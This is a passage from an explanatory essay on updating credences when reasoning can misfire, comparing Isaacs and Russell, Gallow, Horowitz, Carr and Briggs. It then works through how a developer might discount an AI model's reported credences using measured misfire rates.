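Many externalists would describe the agent's evidence differently in the two situations. When the friend comes in, the evidence is that it is the friend, but when a stranger comes in, the agent learns nothing relevant. Conditionalization then prescribes certainty for a friend and 1/2 for a stranger. If the agent tries to do this, it will be certain that half of all strangers are its friend, and its expected score is

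1/2 × 0² + 1/4 × 1² + 1/4 × (1/2)² = 0.3125

This is worse than the 0.25 it would get from not updating. The table also includes metaconditionalization, which here prescribes certainty about who the person is.

| Rule | Credence in "friend" planned for a friend | Credence in "friend" planned for a stranger | Expected score if followed | Expected score if attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
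| Metaconditionalization | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Keep the old credence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on the evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

Conditionalization beats not updating if the agent follows it, but not if the agent merely tries to.

The agent can't rely on noticing that it feels unsure to work out that the person is a stranger, because Isaacs and Russell suppose that its introspection is no better than its eyesight. It can mistake an ambiguous feeling for recognition. They also note that the best plan looks odd, since it calls for certainty only about strangers even though the agent is better at recognising its friend. When the friend comes in, the agent's credence that it is the friend rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the agent has ruled out neither possibility, so it hasn't conditionalized on any set of states.

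An externalist might reject this way of comparing plans. Schwarz says in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence* that it conflicts with a central part of Timothy Williamson's epistemology. For Williamson, someone who sees and recognises a friend knows who it is and can be rationally certain, even if the same disposition would have misled them about a stranger. Isaacs and Russell instead weight the two cases by how probable they were before the door opened. Their result shows which plan has the best expected accuracy in advance, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks what the agent should believe depends on who has actually come in.

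### When conditionalization is the best plan

In Isaacs and Russell's version of the clock, the agent is equally likely to guess the hand's position, the one before it or the one after it. If the agent guesses 2, the hand is equally likely to be at 1, 2 or 3, so the best plan gives each of these positions a credence of 1/3, as does conditionalizing on "1, 2 or 3". Conditionalization is therefore the best plan here, although metaconditionalization is the best rule for an agent that never misfires.

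An agent that plans to conditionalize always scores 0.67 (lower is better), even when it guesses wrong, because the true position is still among the three it considers possible. An agent that plans to metaconditionalize becomes certain of a false position two times in three, so its expected score is 1.33. It would do better to keep its old credences, which would score 0.92.

Misfires also remove the problem with odd and even positions. An agent that conditionalized perfectly would always end up with a credence of 1/3 in the truth about whether the position is odd or even. If the hand is at 1 and the agent mistakenly guesses 2, it conditionalizes on "1, 2 or 3" and has a credence of 2/3 in "odd", which is true. Guessing 12 has the same effect. Since the agent guesses wrong two times in three, its expected Brier score on this question is

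1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.22

This is slightly better than the 0.25 it would get from a credence of 1/2, whereas perfect conditionalization would score 0.44. So the agent can no longer predict that conditionalizing will mislead it.

Schwarz finds it surprising that conditionalization does best, since the plan that Isaacs and Russell prove to be best looks more like Gallow's rule. Conditionalization and the best plan agree on this clock because all three guesses are equally likely. If the agent instead guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time and makes each error 10 per cent of the time, the best plan for a guess of 2 is to assign 0.8 to that position and 0.1 to each neighbour, as in Gallow's example. The expected scores are 0.34 for the best plan, 0.40 for planning to metaconditionalize and 0.67 for planning to conditionalize.

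Planning to metaconditionalize beats planning to conditionalize whenever the agent guesses correctly more than two thirds of the time. This supports Schultheis's point that fallibility alone doesn't restore the case for conditionalization. Externalists would also need the agent's errors to be about as common as its successes at each of the neighbouring positions, and externalism doesn't guarantee that.

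### When the answer depends on the scoring rule

In all the cases so far, the agent can choose any credence to go with each guess, and every strictly proper scoring rule selects the same plan. Different rules can select different plans when some credences are unavailable. In another of Isaacs and Russell's cases, someone's brother, an oboist, hopes for a place at the Juilliard School. He is in the final of a music competition and has an even chance of winning. About 90 per cent of comparable applicants who win such competitions get a place, compared with about 10 per cent of those who don't win.

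The sibling cares too much about this to think steadily. If they aim for a credence of 0.8 or more that the brother will get in, they end up at 1. If they aim for 0.2 or less, they end up at 0, and anything in between leaves them at 0.5. If the brother wins, aiming high gives the sibling a 90 per cent chance of being certain and right, and a 10 per cent chance of being certain and wrong. The expected Brier score is then 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5, so aiming high is better.

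The logarithmic score reverses this result. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a credence of x in a true proposition is −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. Someone who is certain of a falsehood has a credence of 0 in the truth and so gets an infinite penalty. Even a 10 per cent chance of this makes the expected penalty infinite, so the sibling should aim for the middle whatever the result of the competition. Isaacs and Russell compare the choice to William James's contrast between people who care most about finding truth and those who care most about avoiding error.

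If the sibling follows conditionalization, they aim for 0.9, which happens to be one of the best plans under the Brier score because any aim above 0.8 has the same result. But suppose only 78 per cent of winners got a place. The sibling would then aim for 0.78 and end up at 0.5, with a score of 0.25. Aiming for 0.8 would take them to 1, with a lower, and so better, expected score of 0.22. Their best plan would be to aim for a credence slightly higher than the evidence supports, knowing that they will overshoot.

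Schwarz objects that such results conflate two kinds of norm. If someone can only have credences of 0, 0.5 or 1, we can ask which is best for them, but we should also say that all three are wrong if the evidence supports another figure. Imperfect eyesight is different because it is not a sign of irrationality. The distinction seems right, so the music case shows only how someone should manage a known defect in their reasoning. Conditionalization may still describe how they would reason without the defect.

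### Evidence as input or output

The two theories often recommend the same credences. In the café, Gallow's rule also gives 2/3 and 0, if the agent learns that the person is its friend when the friend comes in and learns nothing when a stranger does. But Gallow has to specify in advance what the agent might learn from experience, so evidence is an input to his theory. Isaacs and Russell first describe how an agent's credences depend on the world, then work out the best plan, and only then ask whether some set of propositions plays the role of evidence.

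They prove that a partition plays this role in a guess model only under two conditions. The agent's guess must always fall in the same cell as the actual state, and within a cell, the chance of any particular guess must be the same in every state. For the museum, this means the agent never mistakes an empty car park for a full one, and its guess about whether the museum is closed depends only on the car park. Conditionalizing on the state of the car park is then the best plan. In the café, the partition into "friend" and "stranger" fails the first condition because the agent sometimes guesses the wrong cell.

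Treating evidence as an output avoids the dispute over what the agent learns when it looks at the clock. But we then need to know the agent's error rates for every state, and these may be no easier to establish than what the agent learns. Gallow's rule needs similar rates, but only for each thing the agent might learn from experience.

Isaacs and Russell simplify their guess models by assuming that the agent always ends up with credences it planned for some state, even if it is the wrong one, and that its pattern of errors is the same whichever rule it plans to follow. Gallow's rule has the same limits. He calls agents moderately modest if they might adopt credences planned for the wrong case, and extremely modest if they might adopt credences planned for no case. He says he has no advice for extremely modest agents. To cover the sibling of the oboist, Isaacs and Russell use more general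 planning models that directly specify the probability of ending up with each set of credences under each plan.

| Kind of misfire | Gallow's rule | Guess models | Planning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to the wrong evidence or state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent adopts credences it planned for no case | No | No | Yes |
| Some rules lead to different errors from others | No | No | Yes |
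| Is there a general formula for the best rule? | Yes | Yes | No |

The third kind of misfire is probably common, since an agent is likely to make more mistakes with complicated rules than with simple ones. Schwarz raises a similar objection to guess models, asking why every available plan should involve the same guess about the state of the world. Isaacs and Russell say the guess need not be a real mental event and can just be an aid to calculation. This answers the complaint that nobody guesses before conditionalizing, but the calculation still assumes the same pattern of errors for every rule. Schwarz also doubts that every way a fallible agent can update amounts to planning to follow some rule, and admits he has no general account of which ways are available to it.

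The theories also differ on what the agent should believe about its own update. Gallow's rule gives the agent a credence in each way it might have responded. In Isaacs and Russell's models, the agent's credences concern only the state of the world, which doesn't include its guess, so their results don't determine how sure it should be of what it guessed.

### Whether to assess plans or dispositions

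Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that plans are the wrong thing to assess. People naturally judge a plan in advance by the results they expect when they carry it out, which leads them to consider more than the evidence. An agent carries out its plan for E only if it learns E, which already favours metaconditionalization over conditionalization. It also carries out the plan only if it comes to have the planned credences, which creates a further problem.

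Suppose Horowitz is choosing between a red salamander and a spotted one, and wants you to be right about which she chooses. If you believe she will choose the red one, she will, and if you stay neutral, she tosses a coin. Once you learn that her new pet is a salamander, a credence of 0.5 in "red" seems rational, but its Brier score is 0.25, whereas planning to be certain of "red" guarantees a score of 0. The method therefore recommends a belief for which you have no independent evidence.

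Horowitz considers Schoenfield's proposal to assess plans by the results of attempting them, and replies that it leads even further from conditionalization. This is true in the case of Aisha and the café, but the proposal leads back to conditionalization on a clock where all three guesses are equally likely. In any case, the reply is an objection only for someone who has already decided that conditionalization is correct. Isaacs and Russell are looking for the best plan for a fallible agent, and they accept that it will often differ from conditionalization.

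The salamander is a more serious problem, because trying to be certain of "red" scores just as well as succeeding. Isaacs and Russell avoid such cases by assuming, as Greaves and Wallace do, that the probabilities of the states don't depend on which rule the agent plans to follow. That assumption is reasonable for clocks and strangers, but neither theory covers cases where a belief can make itself true.

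Horowitz proposes that we assess dispositions instead. She compares Connie, who is disposed to conditionalize, with Donnie. Both think that if the pet is a lizard, it is almost certainly green. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie becomes confident that it is green, and Donnie that it is blue. Donnie's disposition is incoherent because it leads him to a belief that is inaccurate by his own lights, given what he has learned. Horowitz also imagines Super-Connie, who responds to everything that will be true when she updates, including facts she hasn't learned. Super-Connie would be more accurate than Connie, but Horowitz argues that we should expect people to respond only to what they have learned.

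Replacing plans with dispositions doesn't by itself change the result. Gallow's published theory is already about dispositions. Isaacs and Russell say that their most general models evaluate the disposition to form beliefs that results from making a plan, and they compare the task to building a robot from a limited set of parts. The agent in the café may plan to conditionalize, but its actual disposition is to become certain, for half of all strangers, that the stranger is its friend. This disposition has an expected accuracy score of 0.3125. If we instead judge the disposition the agent would have without misfires, our account is immodest again.

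The difference comes from Horowitz's standard, which is coherence with what a person has learned, not expected accuracy from the person's own point of view. This standard plausibly explains why Connie responds better than Donnie, and it fits Zendejas Medina's view that conditionalization describes what the evidence supports. But an agent that expects to misfire can't learn from it what to aim for. Horowitz also leaves open how to assess dispositions in detail, and the details matter in Aisha's case. If Aisha were disposed to conditionalize, she would be almost certain that she had enough fuel, even though she knows that pilots in her position get this wrong half the time.

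## How far to discount a reported credence when misfires cannot be noticed

An agent has to choose its plan for updating before the evidence arrives. By the time a developer reads a model's reported credence of 0.9, the model has already updated, perhaps wrongly, and neither of them can tell whether it made a mistake. The developer still has to decide how much to trust the report. The model could also consider how much to trust its own credence, but philosophers disagree about whether an agent that aims only at accuracy can rationally doubt itself, and about what it should do if it can.

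### Whether an agent that aims at accuracy may doubt its credences

In the drug case, Jane knows that her credence is 0.5 but doubts that her evidence supports it. Carr argues that the standard accuracy framework seems to forbid such doubt, whether it is about Jane's starting credences, her update rule or her evidence.

In that framework, the correct rule for pursuing accuracy determines which starting credences are rational. Richard Pettigrew, for example, defends choosing the credences whose worst possible accuracy score is least bad, which means giving equal credence to each of the most specific possibilities. Carr assumes that an ideally rational agent knows the correct rule and the correct measure of accuracy. The agent can then work out which starting credences and which update rule are rational, so it has no room for doubt about either. It also has no doubt about its evidence, because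 by Schoenfield's theorem the update rule with the best expected accuracy makes it certain of what it has learned.

The framework also seems to rule out doubt about what one's credences are, though for a different reason. Suppose that in every state compatible with her evidence, Jane's rule gives her a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis. The claim "my credence in this hypothesis is 0.5" is true in all those states, so she scores best by being certain of it.

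In this last argument, a credence gets a score only in states where the agent holds it. Carr replies that accuracy-first epistemology can't accept this restriction, because no scoring rule is strictly proper under it and proofs such as Greaves and Wallace's rely on strictly proper scores. We can instead treat a set of credences as a mathematical object and score it in every state, including those where Jane's credence is 0.7. In those states the claim that her credence is 0.5 is false, so being certain of that claim no longer has to get the best score.

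Allowing for doubt about evidence requires a further change. Greaves and Wallace score credences in every state, but they tie the update in each state to the evidence the agent receives there. Carr calls this an unmotivated mixture and proposes treating the state and the evidence as separate. Suppose there are four equally likely states, with one body of evidence true in states 1, 2 and 3 and another true in states 2, 3 and 4. States 2 and 3 are compatible with both bodies of evidence, so suppose the agent splits its credence in each of these states evenly between the two. On receiving the first body of evidence, it then has a credence of 1/2 in state 1 and 1/4 in each of states 2 and 3, whereas conditionalization would give 1/3 to each. On the unmarked clock, the same method gives equal credence to three positions, so the agent remains unsure what its evidence is.

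A drawback of the method is that it counts cases the agent knows cannot happen. The agent at the clock knows that it will learn "12, 1 or 2" only when the hand is at 1, yet the calculation also includes learning this when the hand is at 12. Carr acknowledges that such combinations still need a philosophical interpretation, and that other choices within the same framework would restore certainty. Carr also concedes that the accuracy programme may be unable to accommodate doubt about starting credences and update rules. This matters for the drug case because Jane could know exactly what her evidence is and still doubt what it supports, and allowing for doubt about what the evidence is does not obviously help her.

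### Doubt that leaves the credence alone

Even if an agent may doubt its credences, Carr's thesis doesn't settle whether the doubt should change them. "Level-bridgers" hold that it can, because a person's credences about the world must fit their opinion of their own reasoning. "Level-splitters", among whom Carr lists Timothy Williamson, Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, accept the doubt but treat it as irrelevant to everything else the person believes. They would therefore have Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, remain steadfast and keep her credence of 0.99.

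As Schoenfield points out, conditionalization supports that response. Before the flight, Aisha could have asked how likely she would be to have enough fuel if the dials gave these readings at this altitude. The altitude would not have changed the answer.

Bridging the levels doesn't always change a credence. Jane has no more reason to think her credence of 0.5 is too high than too low, so she keeps it. Carr points out that Jane would have reasoned the same way from 0.7 if her evidence had supported 0.7, so keeping her credence doesn't assure her that it was right to begin with.

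The level-splitter's argument applies to someone who has the evidence, not to a developer who has only the model's report. The altitude doesn't change how much fuel the plane has, but it does affect how often pilots are right when they say they have enough. A level-splitter can therefore agree that the developer should discount the report. The dispute matters only for whether the model should discount its own credence.

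### What a report is worth to its receiver

Whoever receives a report r should have a credence in H equal to the probability of H given that report:

P(H | report is r) = P(H and report is r) / P(report is r)

Sometimes this equals r. Horowitz gives the example of someone who believes whatever chance of rain their phone shows. This rule stops working once they look out of the window, because they then have evidence that the forecast didn't use. Similarly, a developer who has read the model's evidence and knows what it supports learns nothing more about H from the report, if only misfires could have altered the report.

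Van Fraassen (1995) defends a similar rule, called Reflection, for a person's own future credences:

old(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, someone who knows that they will be 90 per cent confident of something tomorrow should be 90 per cent confident of it today. Van Fraassen says that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his judgement. Briggs (2009) collects several of these examples in *Distorted Reflection*. David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, then under Reflection you should be 99 per cent confident now that you will be able to fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it. You will remember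 only that you eat spaghetti one evening in ten, so under Reflection your credence that you are eating it now should be 0.1.

Briggs concludes that an agent should obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Few agents can be certain of that, so Briggs also proposes a correction. In Horowitz's statement of it,

old(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r − D

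where D is the expected distortion, the difference between the later credence and the one the agent would have had if it had conditionalized.

The correction follows from the laws of probability under some idealizing assumptions. One is that the possible evidence forms a partition, and the unmarked clock shows why this matters. An agent that conditionalizes perfectly there always has a credence of 1/3 in the truth about whether the hand's position is odd or even. If it reports a credence of 1/3 in "odd", a listener who knows how the clock works can be certain that the position is odd. But because the agent has conditionalized, D is zero and the formula leaves the credence at 1/3. Horowitz concludes more generally that a person who defers to an expert should use everything they know about the situation, even if the expert doesn't know it. The rule for receivers does this, since it depends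 only on how often H is true when the agent gives that report.

The rule also covers reports that don't match the model's credence. Research on introspection hasn't settled how often models can read off their own credences, but a receiver doesn't need to know this to apply the rule, because unfaithful reports only change how often H is true when the model reports 0.9.

### One update in five

Suppose a model reads one of two notices about the museum. The notices are equally likely, and one supports "closed" to a degree of 0.9 and the other to 0.1. In one update in five, whichever notice it has read, the model responds as if it had read the other. It never notices, and it reports the resulting credence faithfully. The four combinations have these probabilities:

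| | Model reports 0.9 | Model reports 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The notice supports 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The notice supports 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the model reports 0.9, the probability that the museum is closed is

(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.74

The same kind of calculation gave 2/3 as the best credence to plan for the guess "friend" in the café. In Briggs's terms, the expected distortion is 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16. By symmetry, a report of 0.1 supports a credence of 0.26.

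A receiver who adopts 0.9 has an expected Brier score of

0.74 × 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.81 = 0.218

and one who adopts 0.74 has an expected score of

0.74 × 0.0676 + 0.26 × 0.5476 ≈ 0.192

If the model never misfired, a report of 0.9 would have an expected score of 0.09. Misfires raise that score by 0.128 for a receiver who trusts the report, and discounting removes only 0.026 of the increase, about a fifth. Discounting corrects the receiver's overconfidence, but the receiver still doesn't know which notice the model read.

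If the misfire rate is m, a reported credence of 0.9 should be discounted to 0.9 − 0.8m. The table lists the discounted credence and the expected scores for several values of m.

| Misfire rate | Value of a report of 0.9 | Score at face value | Score after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.218 | 0.192 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.210 |
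| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.250 |

A receiver who ignored the report and stayed at 0.5 would score 0.25. So if more than one update in four misfires, taking the report at face value is worse than ignoring it. A receiver who discounts the report correctly never does worse than one who ignores it.

The discount also depends on how common each kind of evidence is. If only one notice in five supports "closed", a report of 0.9 is as likely to come from a misfire (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) as from a correct update (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so it justifies a credence of only 0.5.

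Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, whose argument Briggs discusses, defend Reflection with the example of "Rational Joe", who sometimes overestimates the support his evidence gives and sometimes underestimates it, to the same degree on average. They conclude that he obeys Reflection. The model's errors also balance on average. Its average report is 0.5, which matches how often the museum is closed, yet its reports of 0.9 are too high and its reports of 0.1 are too low. Reflection requires errors to cancel out among the occasions when the agent reports the same figure.

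Briggs also considers an argument that departing from Reflection is incoherent because a bookmaker can exploit it. Suppose the model knows its misfire rate but will act on its later credence without discounting it. Before the model reads the notice, the bookmaker pays it 74p for a bet that pays £1 if the museum is closed. The bet counts only if the model's later credence is 0.9. If it is, the model will buy the bet back for 90p, and the bookmaker gains 16p. By adding a side bet on what the credence will be, the bookmaker can guarantee a gain of 8p. Briggs replies that vulnerability to these bets reveals self-doubt, a less serious fault than incoherence. In this example, 74p was the right price, and the model loses money because it later trades on a credence it had good reason to distrust.

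### Three users of the rule

A developer with test questions and an answer key can apply the rule by running an ordinary calibration test, without identifying any misfires. If 148 of 200 claims that the model put at 0.9 are true, the estimate is 0.74, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.68 to 0.80. Small errors in the estimate hardly matter, because being wrong by 0.06 adds only 0.06² = 0.0036 to the expected Brier score.

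The choice of test questions matters more. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor defines the reliability of a way of updating as its average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. A rate measured on short notices may be wrong for a model that has to update on a long report, and the developer can't determine from the calculation which situations are similar enough.

A model that is told its misfire rate can do the developer's calculation and report 0.74, but it also needs to know how often a correct update favours the wrong answer. Schoenfield advises planning for a credence equal to the chance that one's judgement is true. For a model that misfires one time in five, that chance is 0.74 rather than 0.8, because even a correct update favours the wrong answer one time in ten. A level-splitter would tell the model to respond only to the notice it has read. This is poor advice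 for a model that can't tell whether it has responded to the right notice, for the same reason that being steadfast is a bad plan for Aisha.

The experiments described earlier give only indirect evidence of how real models would respond to such information. Blandfort and Pawar's models gained no special self-knowledge from seeing their own measured rates, but they were predicting behaviour, not revising credences. In one task, Zeng and colleagues ask models how likely they are to answer a question correctly. A model that does worse on this task than the dummy predictor would give more accurate reports if it were told its average accuracy and simply repeated the figure, but it would gain no insight into particular answers.

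In a direct test, researchers would tell some copies of a model their true misfire rate, tell others a false rate, and give the rest no rate. If the false rate improved the reports as much as the true one, being told a rate would only have made the model more cautious. The researchers would also have to sample the model's answers to check that its measured credence had moved along with its reported credence.

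The misfire rate is hardest for the model itself to estimate, because its reports don't depend on the rate. In the example with two notices, the model reports 0.9 half the time whether it misfires never, often or always. Checking its updates against the beliefs they produced would not help either. That would repeat Roxanne's mistake in an example from Jonathan Vogel that Beddor discusses. Roxanne reads "full" on her fuel gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right. After a week of this she decides that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. According to Beddor, she should have conditionalized on the readings alone, which would not have let her use conclusions drawn from the gauge as further support for it.

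Running the model again can reveal some misfires. If each run independently misfires 20 per cent of the time, two runs on the same notice will disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of cases. But if fine-tuning makes the model misread the same notice every time, the runs will agree, and only outcomes or an independent judgement of the evidence can expose the error.

The model's estimate of its own reliability may also be far off. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to call at least one function from a list of built-ins when writing code to measure how deeply brackets are nested. It answered 0.92, after considering another way to write the code and dismissing it as less common. It called a listed function in only one of five attempts. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate failure, but a model that underestimated its misfires as badly would hardly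 discount its credences.

If the true misfire rate is 0.2, the three users can expect these results after a report of 0.9:

| User | Credence adopted | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who has measured the rate | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| Model that is told the rate and applies it correctly | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| Model that estimates the rate at 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.207 |
| Model that estimates the rate at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
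| Anyone who does not discount | 0.90 | 0.218 |

In this example, discounting improves the expected score even with a poor estimate of the rate, as long as the estimate is above zero and less than twice the true rate. A model that is unsure of its rate can use the average of the rates it considers possible, weighted by the probability it gives each, because the reported credence falls linearly as the rate rises. But that average is best only by the model's own assessment, and Beddor stresses that credences that maximize expected accuracy by an agent's own assessment can still be highly unreliable.

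### When the discount does harm

Suppose further fine-tuning raises the misfire rate from 0.2 to 0.4. A report of 0.9 should now be read as 0.58, and a developer who still reads it as 0.74 has an expected score of 0.269, which is worse than ignoring the report. The old discount can also do harm if the misfire rate falls. At a rate of 0.05, it scores 0.135, which is worse than the 0.122 from taking the report at face value. When Zeng and colleagues trained models, they mostly kept the answers they had recorded beforehand, reasoning that the training changed the models only slightly. A developer can't assume this after fine-tuning that was meant to change the model's beliefs, and has to measure the rate again.

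**A correction that misfires.** By assumption, Aisha can still carry out the correction despite her impairment, but a model that discounts its own credence relies on the same network that may have misfired. Suppose the model sometimes applies the correction for the opposite report and states 0.26 instead of 0.74. Each such error adds 0.48² ≈ 0.23 to the expected score, nine times the amount that correct discounting removes. If one correction in nine goes wrong this way, the model does no better than if it had left its credence at 0.9.

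Correcting the correction could introduce another error. A developer can avoid this regress by treating the final figure as the report. If one correction in ten goes wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the misfires, the developer would discount a stated 0.74 to 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ 0.69. The developer can use the discounted figure without knowing how many steps the model took to reach its answer.

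Calibration training may teach a model to report 0.74 where it used to report 0.9. If a developer still subtracts 0.16, the result is 0.58, which is as far below the right figure as 0.9 was above it. The expected score is again 0.218, so the second discount cancels the benefit of the first. The same thing happens if a developer puts the misfire rate in the model's prompt and a user who doesn't know this also discounts the reply. The correction therefore has to fit the reports the model gives now, as the user will see them, and should be zero if those reports are already calibrated.

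**Errors in one direction.** With balanced errors and equally likely notices, discounting moves every report towards 0.5, and it is tempting to treat this as a general rule. Suppose instead that the model never misreads the notice that supports "closed" but misreads the other notice two times in five. One update in five still misfires. A report of 0.9 is now worth

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 0.67

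while a report of 0.1 is worth exactly 0.1, because the model gives it only when it has read the notice correctly. A receiver who moves both reports towards 0.5 as before, to 0.74 and 0.26, discounts the first too little and the second for no reason. Averaged over both reports, the expected score is 0.192, compared with 0.181 for the correct values. The developer can detect the imbalance by comparing averages. The model's mean report is 0.66, but the museum is closed only half the time.

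In the extreme case, everyone who takes the drug LSQ reports a credence of 0.99 that they can fly, so the report is no evidence that they can. Discounting the credence to 0.5 would still treat them as having an even chance of being able to fly. The right response is to return to the credence one had before hearing the report, which for human flight is close to zero.
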